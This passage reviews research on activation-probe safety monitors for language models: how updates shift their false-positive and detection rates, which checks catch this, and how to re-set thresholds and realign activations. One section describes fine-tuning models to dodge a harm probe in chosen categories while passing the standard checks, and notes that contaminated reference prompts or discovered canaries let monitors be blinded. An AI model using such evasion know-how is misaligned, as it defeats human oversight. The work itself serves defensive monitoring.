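**The choice of layer** explains part of the gap. Duan's figures combine six depths, including some that a developer would probably reject. The largest drop in AUROC that Shire and Kim found was 0.006 at their selected layer and 0.106 when they included other layers. But in eight of their ten cases, AUROC fell by less than 0.05 even at the worst layer, and in Duan's tests fine-tuning degraded the monitors at most of the depths tested.

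**Regularisation** keeps a probe's weights small, which stops it from relying on chance patterns in the training examples. Shire and Kim regularised strongly, and their largest fall at any layer was 0.106. With the weaker default setting, it was 0.157. Tsatsos's probes kept working even though he used that default and trained on only about 400 prompts, so weak regularisation is not enough on its own to make a probe fragile.

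**A low initial AUROC** makes large drops more likely, which helps to explain the differences between Duan's monitors. It does not explain why the studies disagree, because Tsatsos's probes started lower than Duan's harmfulness probes and lost less AUROC.

**Overlap between the training data and the monitor** could still explain why harmfulness monitors degrade, because the losses Duan found came mainly from safety tuning. However, instruction-tuned chat models have usually had safety training too, and Tsatsos's probes did slightly better on most of them than on the base models.

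Of these explanations, token position and the kind of fine-tuning would be the easiest to separate. A researcher could run the same prompts through Duan's adapters and the official chat version of one base model, then score them with both final-token probes and probes that average over all tokens. Until someone runs this test, a developer who fine-tunes with LoRA has more reason to expect the losses Duan reports than those Tsatsos reports, particularly with a privacy monitor.

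## Checking a monitor's alarm rate after an update

A frozen probe can keep its AUROC and still fail at its old threshold. In a constructed example from *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026), shifting every score by the same amount cut accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55%. Shire and Kim measured how much real updates change the alarm rate and compared several ways for an operator to measure that change.

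### False positives and detection at a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim scored the same prompts before and after each update, keeping the threshold fixed at the value that gave 1% false positives before the update. Their main results come from 18 tests in two phases. Phase 1 covers six updates that turned a base model into a chat model and one that replaced a base model with a new version. They repeated two of these seven tests on another dataset. Phase 2 covers four new releases of chat models and five single steps of post-training. Each result is an average over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, with one part used to set the threshold and the other to measure the false-positive rate.

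In Phase 1, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests. In Phase 2, it at least doubled in two tests, fell by more than half in one and stayed between those limits in the other six. AUROC barely changed in any of the 18 tests. The table shows eight of them.

| Update | Phase | False positives, multiplied by | Detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat (Aegis 2.0 prompts) | 1 | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
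| The same update (WildGuardMix prompts) | 1 | 9.5 | 71% → 89% | 0.970 → 0.967 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 1 | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base models | 1 | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1 | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, preference tuning | 2 | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
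| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The false-positive rate rose most in one test, from 1.01% to 15.12%. Detection also rose in all ten tests where the monitor failed closed, including this one.

The new version of the Mistral chat model had the opposite effect. Detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and false positives fell to about a twentieth of their old rate. The monitor failed open in only this one test, so the result doesn't show how common such failures are.

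### Why the two phases cannot be compared

The experiment can't show that turning a base model into a chat model is risky for a threshold while later updates are fairly safe, because the two phases also differ in how the models read the prompts. In Phase 1, the models received the raw text, and the probe averaged over every token. In Phase 2, the chat models received each prompt in their own chat format, and the probe averaged over only the user's tokens. Shire and Kim also chose the Phase 2 updates by a rule they had fixed before scoring anything, but had no such rule for Phase 1.

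The same model update can raise a monitor's false-positive rate with one probe setup and lower it with another. In Shire and Kim's earlier run of Phase 2, moving from the Llama 3 chat model to Llama 3.1 more than doubled the false-positive rate, and moving from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 left it unchanged. When they reran Phase 2 with last-position probes, the Llama update halved the rate and the Qwen update cut it by three-quarters. Both updates also change the system text that the chat format puts before the user's message, so the change in results could come from the token position, the added text or the newly chosen layers.

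Some evidence still suggests that updates change the false-positive rate less once a model has been post-trained. The four post-training steps after supervised fine-tuning in Phase 2 multiplied the rate by between 0.78 and 1.06. Shire and Kim also describe an anonymous study of OLMo 3 and Apertus, another open model. Using a 5% threshold, that study found that updates to an already post-trained model changed the false-positive rate less than updates to a base model.

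### Two numbers that account for most of the change

To find out what had happened to the benign scores, Shire and Kim asked how much of the change in false positives follows from their mean and standard deviation alone. Call these μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. Their two-moment model moves and stretches each old score s:

s → μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

The statistical model then counts how many of the transformed scores reach the old threshold. In Phase 2, the modelled change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90.5% of 63 tests at several layers, compared with 73% for a simpler model that used only the shift in the mean. Most of those tests were easy because the rate had hardly changed. In the 22 where it had changed, the full model was within that range 77% of the time and the simpler one 41%. The method can't forecast a change, only account for it afterwards,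 because it requires the updated model's scores on the same prompts whose false-positive rate it estimates.

The shift in the mean can be large even when the activations move almost at right angles to the probe's direction w. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 for 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The average benign activation moved 51 units, where a unit is one standard deviation of a coordinate. The cosine between this movement and w was only 0.041, but that still gives a shift of about 2.1 units along w. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, the average moved 29 units with a cosine of −0.001, or about 0.04 units along w. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 21 times its target after the safety training and 1.6 times after the general training.

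### AUROC on kept labels

An operator who still has the old labelled prompts can run them through the updated model and compare the monitor's AUROC before and after the update. Shire and Kim tested this check, using Duan's cut-offs for a big drop and an unusable probe, and the checks below on 156 Phase 1 tests that covered every second layer of the models. They counted a test as damaged if the monitor had failed closed or open. On average across divisions of the prompts, about 103 of the 156 tests met this definition.

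The AUROC check flagged 1.9% of the damaged tests. It raised no false alarms, but these were unlikely because it rarely flagged anything. Tsatsos, who judged probes by AUROC, also reports that at their default threshold they flagged 29–42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

### General measures of similarity

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' activations on the same prompts and needs no labels. It equals 1 when the activations match apart from a rotation and an overall change of scale. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the false-positive rate tripled. One reason is that CKA subtracts each model's mean activation before comparing the two, which removes any shift that is the same for all prompts, and that kind of shift is what pushes benign scores over a threshold.

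Another common measure is the cosine between the probe's direction before and after the update. Varshney shows that this number means little without the sample size. Even on an unchanged model, two mean-difference directions computed from different prompts will disagree because of sampling noise. Their expected cosine is about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts per class across both halves of the sample, d is the number of coordinates, and ρ is the distance between the class means divided by the typical standard deviation of one coordinate. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 prompts per class, Varshney measured an agreement of 0.979 to 0.994, depending on the layer. A published study had taken a cosine of 0.996 between refusal directions before and after quantisation as a sign that the direction survived, but it gave no sample size. Sampling noise alone could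 produce a cosine anywhere from about 0.96 to above 0.998, depending on the sample size and on how ρ carries over to a larger model.

An update can make the direction harder to estimate as well as turning it, so the difference between the old and new directions should be compared with the noise in estimates from the updated model. For 4-bit quantisation, Varshney found a cosine of 0.965 between the old and new directions, and 0.980 between directions estimated from two halves of the data in the quantised model. The gap between these cosines was more than twice the variation between random splits, so the direction had turned. However, Tsatsos's results show that a turn of this size need not harm a monitor's ranking.

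### Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test directly compares the stored benign prompts' scores from before and after the update, measuring the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Shire and Kim found that it flagged 96.6% of the damaged tests but cleared only 54.3% of the undamaged ones.

The test is too sensitive because it responds to shifts anywhere in the distribution, including far below the threshold, where most benign scores lie. With 1,000 prompts, a gap of about 0.06 is significant at the conventional 5% level. If the scores are normally distributed, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations produces a gap of that size but raises a 1% false-positive rate only to about 1.5%.

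### Recounting alarms on stored benign prompts

The most direct check is to run the stored benign prompts through the updated model and count how many scores reach the old threshold. This check flagged 93.6% of the damaged tests and cleared 88.6% of the undamaged ones. The operator needs the prompts themselves, not just their old scores, and must run them through the new model once. Counting alarms in live traffic is no substitute, because a rise could also come from an increase in attacks.

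Many of the errors probably come from small counts. At a 1% threshold, 1,000 stored prompts produce ten alarms. If an update doubles the true rate, the expected count is 20, give or take four, so a change close to the cut-off will often fall on the wrong side of it. With 5,000 prompts, the same doubling gives 100 alarms, give or take ten.

The stored prompts also have to resemble the benign traffic the operator cares about. When Shire and Kim moved from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini with the same probe and threshold, the false-positive rate rose by a factor of 1.2 on WildGuardMix but 2.2 on XSTest's safe prompts, which contain words that sound dangerous. An operator could count alarms on such prompts separately, so that a large number of easier prompts doesn't hide the increase.

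### Estimating the rate from the mean and spread

Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check replaces the count with a calculation. If T is the old threshold and benign scores are roughly normal, the false-positive rate has changed by the factor

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

The check raises a flag when G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose that benign scores had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the threshold is 2.33, and after the update the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 1.1. Then

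(2.33 − 0.5) / 1.1 = 1.66

and 1 − Φ(1.66) is about 4.8%. The old rate was 1%, so G is almost 5 and the check raises a flag. The shift alone would have given 3.4%, and the wider spread alone 1.7%.

The same change raises the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. In this example it triples a 5% rate, multiplies a 1% rate by almost five and multiplies a 0.1% rate by about nine. Shire and Kim's results fit this pattern, with 6 of the 18 main tests leaving the two-fold band when thresholds were set for 5% false positives, compared with 11 at 1%. Operators who run at rates far below 1% will probably see larger relative changes.

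| Check | Prompts needed | Damaged tests flagged | Undamaged tests cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Labelled harmful and benign | 1.9% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Benign | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Recount | Benign | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Estimated rate | Benign | 91.8% | 89.8% |

The recount and the estimate perform too similarly to rank, especially since the tests come from only seven updates and Shire and Kim give no confidence intervals. Both would also look worse if damaging updates were rare. If one update in ten were damaging, about half of the estimated-rate check's flags would be false alarms, as would about four in five of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's.

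The estimate has an advantage over the recount when the operator has few prompts, because it uses all the scores, not just the few above the threshold. This roughly halves the random error if the scores are normally distributed. Shire and Kim found that, with 200 stored prompts, the estimate distinguished damaged from undamaged tests better than the recount did.

The estimated-rate check is weak because it assumes that scores are normally distributed. When Shire and Kim shifted the scores up or down by constant amounts, the check still caught 95% of the damage but cleared only 57% of the undamaged cases. At least four-fifths of its false alarms followed downward shifts. In eight of nine Phase 1 tests, the benign scores had more extreme high values than a normal distribution would, which may be why the true rate fell less than the formula implied. The evidence for that explanation is mixed,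 since one of the four predictions they drew from it failed. Recounting produced fewer false alarms after downward shifts, so an operator with several thousand stored prompts has good reason to trust the count over the estimate when they disagree.

### How far the rate moves without an update

A monitor can miss its target false-positive rate even on an unchanged model, because the threshold is set from a limited sample. With 1,000 benign prompts and a 1% target, the true rate at the chosen threshold has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Shire and Kim therefore ran a stricter test on the seven Phase 1 updates with Aegis 2.0 prompts, to check whether the updated model missed the target by more than the old model did on fresh prompts. At a 1% target, only the Mistral and Gemma updates clearly did. At 5%, where chance matters less, six of the seven did. The "8 of 9" result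 compares the same prompts before and after the update, so it shows that the rates changed. In several tests, though, the new rate was no further from 1% than chance error in setting the threshold could have put it.

The false alarm rate misses its target by more when the new inputs differ from those used to set the threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) monitored an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B that read tool results containing planted instructions. Gao counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt among ten tries at a task. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test tasks, even though the model had not changed.

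Gao also gives the smallest sample that can support a guarantee. To be confident at level 1 − δ that the false-positive rate is at most α, the operator needs at least

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

independent benign examples. For 95% confidence in a 5% rate, m is 59, and for a 1% rate it is 299. With so few examples the threshold has to sit at the highest benign score, where it may miss most attacks. In one of Gao's experiments there were only 23 independent benign examples, too few to guarantee even a 10% rate.

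A shift matters more for agents because the monitor reads many steps in each task. If each of ten steps has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 9.6% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one. At 15.12%, the rate in Shire and Kim's worst case, 81% of harmless tasks would. Real steps are not independent, so these figures are rough, but they are a reason to recount alarms per task as well as per prompt.

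Hardware and arithmetic also change the scores slightly. GPUs round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on how many inputs they process together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with different batch sizes and number formats. At the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of the probes' decisions changed (about one in 1,300). None of 201,960 decisions changed when only the batch size varied and the arithmetic was 32-bit.

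By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of decisions changed, mostly because rounding had led the model to write different words. Where the two runs had the same tokens at the positions Khatri checked, only 0.15% of decisions changed, compared with 12.9% where the tokens differed. AUROC moved by at most 0.0005. Accuracy moved by only 0.3 percentage points because changes in opposite directions cancelled out, so Khatri recommends reporting how often two runs agree on individual inputs.

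Khatri's probes detected spam and the sentiment of film reviews. A safety monitor with a threshold far out in the tail of the score distribution may be more sensitive to rounding. Shire and Kim tested that case on one model, Mistral-7B v0.1, using two types of GPU. The activations differed at 16 of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3%. Rounding cannot plausibly explain a rate that doubles. To rule out rounding for a particular monitor, an operator can run the old model in the new serving setup before changing the weights. If the monitor reads the model's answers, both models should process the same stored text, or the check will also pick up differences between their answers.

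### Deciding which monitors to check first

An operator with many monitors may want to know which ones an update is most likely to damage before running any of them. Duan trained models to predict the change in AUROC from information available in advance: the type of update, the layer and property being monitored, the probe's original performance, and geometric features such as the distance between the class means. He compared them with lookup tables that gave the average past change for similar cases. He scored both by the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

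| What the predictor had not seen | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type of update in a broad sense, such as all LoRA runs | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |
| The particular update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| The monitored property | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| The language model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |

Duan had set a margin of 0.05 as the mark of success, and the predictor missed it only for an unseen language model. An operator with a different model would be in that situation, and Duan had only two models to learn from. Duan describes the predictor's role as "triage, not certification". When 30% of the monitors could be rechecked, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the methods Duan compared it with.

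The predictor is also a poor guide for an operator who cares about alarms, because it predicts lost AUROC. Across Shire and Kim's 156 tests, the correlation between lost AUROC and a change in the false-positive rate was 0.37, with an interval that included zero. Recounting alarms takes a single pass over stored prompts, so it is usually simpler to recount for every monitor and use the predictor only to decide where labelled data is needed.

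### Lost detection that benign prompts cannot reveal

The recount and the estimated-rate check use no harmful prompts, so both miss a loss of detection that doesn't change the scores on benign prompts. AUROC does use harmful prompts, but it averages over all of them. For example, if a monitor has an AUROC of 0.98 and drops to chance on a category that makes up 5% of the harmful prompts, its overall AUROC falls only to about 0.956. That drop is too small to count under Duan's criteria.

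Shire and Kim showed that an attacker who controls the update can exploit this. They trained 30 versions of a Mistral chat model, each to lower the probe's scores on one of three harm categories while changing as little else as possible. Overall AUROC never fell by as much as 0.05, and the overall false-positive rate stayed within a factor of 1.5 of its value after a normal update. For one category, the probe's detection rate fell by at least 10 percentage points on three of the five models trained with the stronger attack, without triggering either the AUROC check or the estimated-rate check. These were deliberate attacks, so the results don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning has the same effect.

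A check on labelled harmful prompts did find the loss of detection. Shire and Kim held back 47 to 99 of these prompts, which they call canaries, for each of the three categories and checked whether detection had fallen in any category. This flagged all eight of the strongly attacked models that had lost at least 10 points of detection at both the old threshold and a re-set one. However, Shire and Kim designed the check after seeing the attack, and no attacker tried to get around it.

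The canary prompts were better for revealing a drop in detection than for measuring its size, as expected from such small samples. With 47 prompts and a detection rate near 75%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. Canaries also reveal losses only in the categories they cover, and an attacker who learns which prompts they are can train the updated model so that the monitor still flags them.

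## Re-setting the threshold and the input scaling

When a recount shows that an update has changed the alarm rate, the cheapest repair is to re-set the threshold on stored benign prompts.

### The procedure

1. Run the stored benign prompts through the updated model and record the frozen probe's score for each.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Put the threshold at the score that 1% of the prompts reach. With 1,000 prompts, this is the tenth-highest score.
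4. Count how many of a separate set of benign prompts reach the new threshold.

An operator who has just recounted alarms already has the scores needed for the first step. The last step needs separate prompts because the prompts used to set the threshold meet the 1% target automatically.

Shire and Kim tried this on the nine tests in their first phase. Averaged over many random splits of the prompts, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target with stored prompts, and between 0.96 and 1.02 times with fresh prompts from the same datasets. For a probe with one hidden layer, the re-set brought the rate within a factor of two of the target in all nine tests. None of these updates had made the monitor fail open, but the re-set also corrected the rate when Shire and Kim artificially lowered every score.

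Re-setting the threshold does not always restore the old detection rate. The worst case was the update of Mistral-7B to its chat version. At the old threshold, detection rose from 40% to 79%, but false alarms rose too. After the re-set, detection was 35%. On a second dataset, detection was 71% before the same update and 63% after the update and re-set. In the other seven tests, detection after the re-set was close to its earlier level or higher. If detection is too low at the target false-alarm rate, the operator has to accept more false alarms or retrain the probe.

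### How many prompts the re-set needs

Those averages hide how far a single re-set can miss. If the threshold rests on n prompts and the target rate is p, the true rate has a standard deviation of about

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, this gives the 0.3 percentage points mentioned earlier, so the true rate will usually be within 0.6 points of 1%. On a service with a million benign requests a day, an operator aiming for 10,000 daily false alarms could get anywhere from about 4,000 to 16,000. With 5,000 prompts, the threshold is set at the fiftieth-highest score, and the margin shrinks from 0.6 to about 0.3 points.

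The number of alarms in the confirmation set also varies by chance. After a re-set on 1,000 prompts, a second set of 1,000 could produce anywhere from about one to 19 alarms even if nothing is wrong. With 5,000 prompts in each set, the range is about 30 to 70.

A stricter target needs many more prompts, because only the few highest scores determine the threshold. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule:

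n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

where r is the acceptable relative error, so that r = 0.5 at a 1% target allows a rate between 0.5% and 1.5%.

| Target false-positive rate | Prompts for ±50% | Prompts for ±25% | Prompts for ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 320 | 1,280 | 8,000 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |

### Repairs that use other prompts

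Shire and Kim also tested two repairs that can run on unlabelled live traffic, which the operator has in quantity. Quantile transfer moves the threshold so that the same share of prompts reaches it as before the update. If 17 of 1,000 traffic prompts reached the old threshold before the update, the new threshold is set where 17 of 1,000 reach it afterwards. Restandardisation keeps the threshold and corrects the scaling of the probe's inputs.

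| Repair | Prompts used | False-positive rate divided by target |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold re-set | Stored benign prompts | 0.98–1.02 |
| Quantile transfer | Traffic, 1% harmful before and after | 0.98–1.09 |
| Quantile transfer | Traffic, harmful share rises from 1% to 5% | 0.12–0.31 |
| Restandardisation | The probe's own training prompts, half of them harmful | 1.01–1.71 |
| Restandardisation | Traffic, 1% harmful | 4.7–24 |

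#### Quantile transfer and the share of attacks

Quantile transfer makes a monitor less sensitive when attacks become more common. In the earlier example, benign scores are centred on 0, harmful scores are centred on 3 and the threshold is 2.33. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, about 10 benign and 7 or 8 harmful prompts reach the threshold, or about 17 in all. Now suppose that the update leaves the scores unchanged, but 50 of the next 1,000 prompts are harmful. The threshold has to rise to about 3.4 to keep the number of flagged prompts at 17. The false positive rate falls to 0.03%, but detection falls from 75% to 34%.

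Shire and Kim found the same effect on real scores. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, detection dropped to 21–23% on one dataset and to about 32% on the other. When it rose to 25%, the monitor caught no more than 7% of harmful prompts.

The danger depends on how the share of requests that are harmful compares with the target rate. The earlier example of a hundred attacks among a million requests produces 75 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so a fivefold rise in attacks would increase the total number of alarms by about 3%. At a target rate of 0.01%, the same rise would increase the total by about three-quarters.

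#### Why restandardising on traffic overshoots

Write h_j for coordinate j of an activation, and m_j and σ_j for the mean and standard deviation that scale it. The frozen score is

s = Σ_j w_j (h_j − m_j)/σ_j + b

If the operator replaces each mean m_j with a new value m′_j, the score becomes

s + Σ_j w_j (m_j − m′_j)/σ_j

Using new means adds a sum that does not contain h, so it shifts every input's score by the same amount. A new threshold could have the same effect. Only new standard deviations can change how a probe ranks its inputs. Shire and Kim estimate that the means alone accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement from restandardisation.

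The size of the move depends on which prompts supply the new means. Developers often train probes on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. In the example, such a training set has an average score of 1.5, halfway between the classes. Restandardising gives the new reference prompts that same average. But traffic with 1% harmful prompts should average only 0.03, so re-centring on it adds 1.47 to every score. The benign mean is now 1.47 and the threshold is still 2.33, which gives

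1 − Φ(2.33 − 1.47) ≈ 19%

or about 20 times the target, without any update at all.

The error is larger when the classes are further apart. This fits the results. The rate overshot by a factor of 5 to 10 on Aegis 2.0, where the probes had an AUROC of about 0.92, and by a factor of 22 to 24 on WildGuardMix, where the AUROC was about 0.97. Purely benign prompts cause the same overshoot. In eight of the nine tests, restandardising on either kind of prompt was worse than doing nothing.

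Restandardisation therefore needs reference prompts with the same mix of classes as the original training set. An operator who has the original training prompts can use them, though re-setting the threshold on benign prompts gets closer to the target. Restandardising and then re-setting the threshold would remove any constant offset, but is only worthwhile if the new standard deviations improve the ranking.

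### Which benign prompts to use

Re-setting the threshold gives the target false-alarm rate only on prompts like those used to set it. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) set thresholds for 5% false alarms on the benign part of a prompt-injection dataset, then tested the probes on XSTest's safe prompts. Probes trained directly on the model flagged 27% of them, and probes carried over from another model flagged 31%. Setting the threshold on half of XSTest's safe prompts brought false alarms on the other half to about 5%.

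A threshold set on matching prompts gives the right false-alarm rate for any score, even a useless one, so that 5% did not show that a probe was any good. At the same 5%, the methods Alpman and Altun compared caught from 6% to 86% of the unsafe prompts.

Real users' prompts also differ from the tidy instructions in public datasets. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for linear probes on four chat models, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a set of human-written instructions for training models. The probes flagged 12–26% of benign prompts in two collections of real conversations. The small sample did not seem to be the main cause. When the threshold for another detector was set on equally small samples of real prompts, the false-positive rate was lower, so the choice of prompts mattered more than their number. Part of the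 problem may be that the probes were trained on other Dolly prompts and so learned to give that style of writing low scores.

When the team set the thresholds on real prompts instead, false positives fell to about 5% or less. Average detection also fell, from 77–95% to 40–71%, across twelve families of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals. As with the Mistral update, much of the earlier detection had come from thresholds that were too low.

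Thresholds chosen to catch harmful prompts don't carry over either. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, and it caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

The best reference is therefore a sample of the service's own benign traffic, with unusual kinds of prompt in their natural proportions. Benign prompts that sound harmful raise far more false alarms than ordinary instructions, of which Tsatsos's probes flagged at most 3%. If harmful-sounding prompts made up 1% of benign traffic and the monitor flagged 35% of them, they would add 0.35 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, about a third of the total allowed under a 1% limit. The threshold would be too low if the reference left these prompts out, and far too high if it consisted mostly of them.

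A separate classifier or a human reviewer has to confirm that the sampled prompts are benign. If the operator instead uses the monitor being recalibrated and removes every prompt it flags, the sample loses its highest benign scores and the new threshold comes out too low. The operator also needs to refresh the sample as traffic changes, while keeping the old one to compare successive models on the same prompts.

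### One scale for several thresholds

Some operators use several thresholds on the same score, for example to log a request, send it for review or block it. Berlin's method re-sets all of them together at each release by calibrating the whole false-positive curve. It sorts the n benign scores and gives the k-th highest an estimated false-positive rate of

(k − 0.3175) / (n + 0.365)

It then interpolates between these points and converts every raw score to a fixed scale on which 0.3 means a 1% false-positive rate, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%. After an update, the developer recalculates the conversion, and downstream systems keep their thresholds.

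Berlin tested this on credit-card fraud, using 59,706 benign transactions to fit the curve and 139,315 to check it. The actual false-alarm rates were 1.02% for a 1% target, 0.1005% for 0.1% and 0.0093% for 0.01%. The last figure comes from 13 false alarms, so the true rate could be from 0.005% to 0.016%. The test used a single detector and did not involve an update. Applying the method to an activation monitor requires the same data as a single re-set, which is enough representative prompts to set the strictest threshold.

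### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

After a plain re-set of the threshold, the result exceeds the target about half the time. An operator who needs a firmer limit can choose a stricter threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing one.

Conformal risk control limits the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration samples. If k of n benign examples raise an alarm, it requires

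(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

With 1,000 examples and a 1% target, this allows nine alarms instead of ten, so it has almost no downside. But any particular sample can still give a rate above 1%.

The stronger guarantee holds for all but a chosen share of possible calibration sets, such as 5%. Gao uses an exact version for activation monitors. To limit the false-positive rate to 1% with 95% confidence, this version sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of 1,000 calibration scores and raises an alarm only for scores above it. The average false-positive rate is then about 0.5%, half the limit, so the monitor catches somewhat less than it would at a rate of 1%. With 5,000 calibration examples, the threshold is at about the 39th-highest score and the average rate is about 0.8%.

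Schirmer and colleagues tested both kinds of guarantee on signals from separate verifier models, which checked mathematical solutions and looked for harmful replies in conversations, and false alarms stayed within the limits. They treated each whole response or conversation as one example and counted it as a false alarm if any step crossed the threshold. A monitor that scores every token or every action of an agent likewise needs to be calibrated on the highest score in each conversation or task.

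Both guarantees require the calibration examples to be exchangeable with those the monitor will score, meaning roughly that they come from the same population in no special order. The stronger guarantee, as Gao applies it, also requires the examples to be independent. Scores from before an update don't meet these conditions. Scores from after the update can meet them if the prompts come from the deployment's own traffic, as Shire and Kim point out.

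Otherwise the false-alarm rate can far exceed the limit. In Gao's agent experiment, the calibration tasks supported a limit of 8.9% with 95% confidence, but false alarms reached 18.7%. Gao calculates that a result that bad would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time if both sets of tasks came from the same population.

### Protecting the reference prompts

Because only a handful of scores determine the threshold, a few harmful prompts in a supposedly benign reference set can push it too high. Shire and Kim found that a small amount of contamination left the monitor catching almost no harmful prompts. The false-positive rate would then be very low, so counting false positives on clean benign prompts would not reveal the failure unless the operator treated an unusually low count as a warning.

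The stored prompts therefore need the same protection as the monitor's own code. Few people should be able to change them, and a checksum can confirm before each re-set that nobody has. These measures cannot protect live traffic, since anyone who uses the service contributes to it. A person can also read the stored prompts that score above the proposed threshold, since a 1% target leaves only about ten in a set of 1,000, or fifty in a set of 5,000.

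### Labelled test sets for each kind of harm

As a last safeguard, the operator scores labelled canary prompts from each harm category after every re-set. If the reference were contaminated, detection of these prompts would collapse. Each category has its own set because an average can hide a complete failure in one of them. On Llama-2, the linear probe tested by Tehabsim and colleagues caught an average of 71% of jailbreak prompts across the twelve families, but only 0.2% of one family.

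A small change in the threshold can also greatly change the detection rate for one category. With another detector that reads Llama-2's activations, detection of that same family rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. When the threshold is re-set on 1,000 prompts to target a 5% false-positive rate, that rate has a margin of about 1.4 points either way, so chance could account for much of such a difference in false-positive rates.

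Scoring the same prompts before and after the update makes a small set more informative. Suppose a category has 100 prompts, and after the update the monitor misses 12 it used to catch and catches two it used to miss. Detection falls by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.6 points. If the 100 prompts were different each time and detection was near 75%, the standard error would be about 6 points. The comparison should use both the old and the re-set threshold, since a change in the overall alarm rate can hide a loss in one category or be mistaken for one.

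These prompts must stay out of the updated model's training data, which is hard to ensure. Before fine-tuning on a public safety dataset, Shire and Kim removed 7,598 examples whose opening prompt matched one of their stored prompts. They later found 763 of their stored prompts elsewhere in the conversations the model had trained on. An operator can avoid such leaks by writing new test prompts and never publishing them.

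## Mapping new activations back to the old model's

Realignment is meant to restore a ranking that worsened because the class direction rotated, which a new threshold can't do. It uses anchors, the unlabelled texts run through both models, to map the new activations back to the old coordinates. The frozen probe then scores the mapped activations. Alignment for brain-computer interfaces works in much the same way.

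The anchors don't need to be labeled harmful or benign, because the map only relates one model's activations to the other's. Every probe that reads the same layer can therefore use the same map.

### Ridge regression and Procrustes

Suppose there are N anchors and each activation has d coordinates. Let X be the table of the new model's activations, with one row per anchor, and let Y be the same table for the old model. We then subtract each model's mean activation over the anchors, μ_new or μ_old, from every row of its table.

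Ridge regression finds the d × d matrix M that minimises

‖XM − Y‖² + λ‖M‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. The first term measures how badly the mapped activations miss the old ones. The second penalises large entries in M, which keeps the map from fitting chance patterns in the anchors. The solution is

M = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. Shire and Kim choose λ by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the map on four-fifths of the anchors and tests it on the rest.

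Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. It finds the matrix Q that minimises

‖XQ − Y‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

The solution comes from a singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation or reflection. For XᵀY this gives

XᵀY = UΣVᵀ

and the best map leaves out the stretch Σ:

Q = UVᵀ

This follows from expanding the quantity to minimise as ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so only the last term depends on Q, and tr(QᵀXᵀY) is largest when Q = UVᵀ. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses both maps to compare face-recognition networks.

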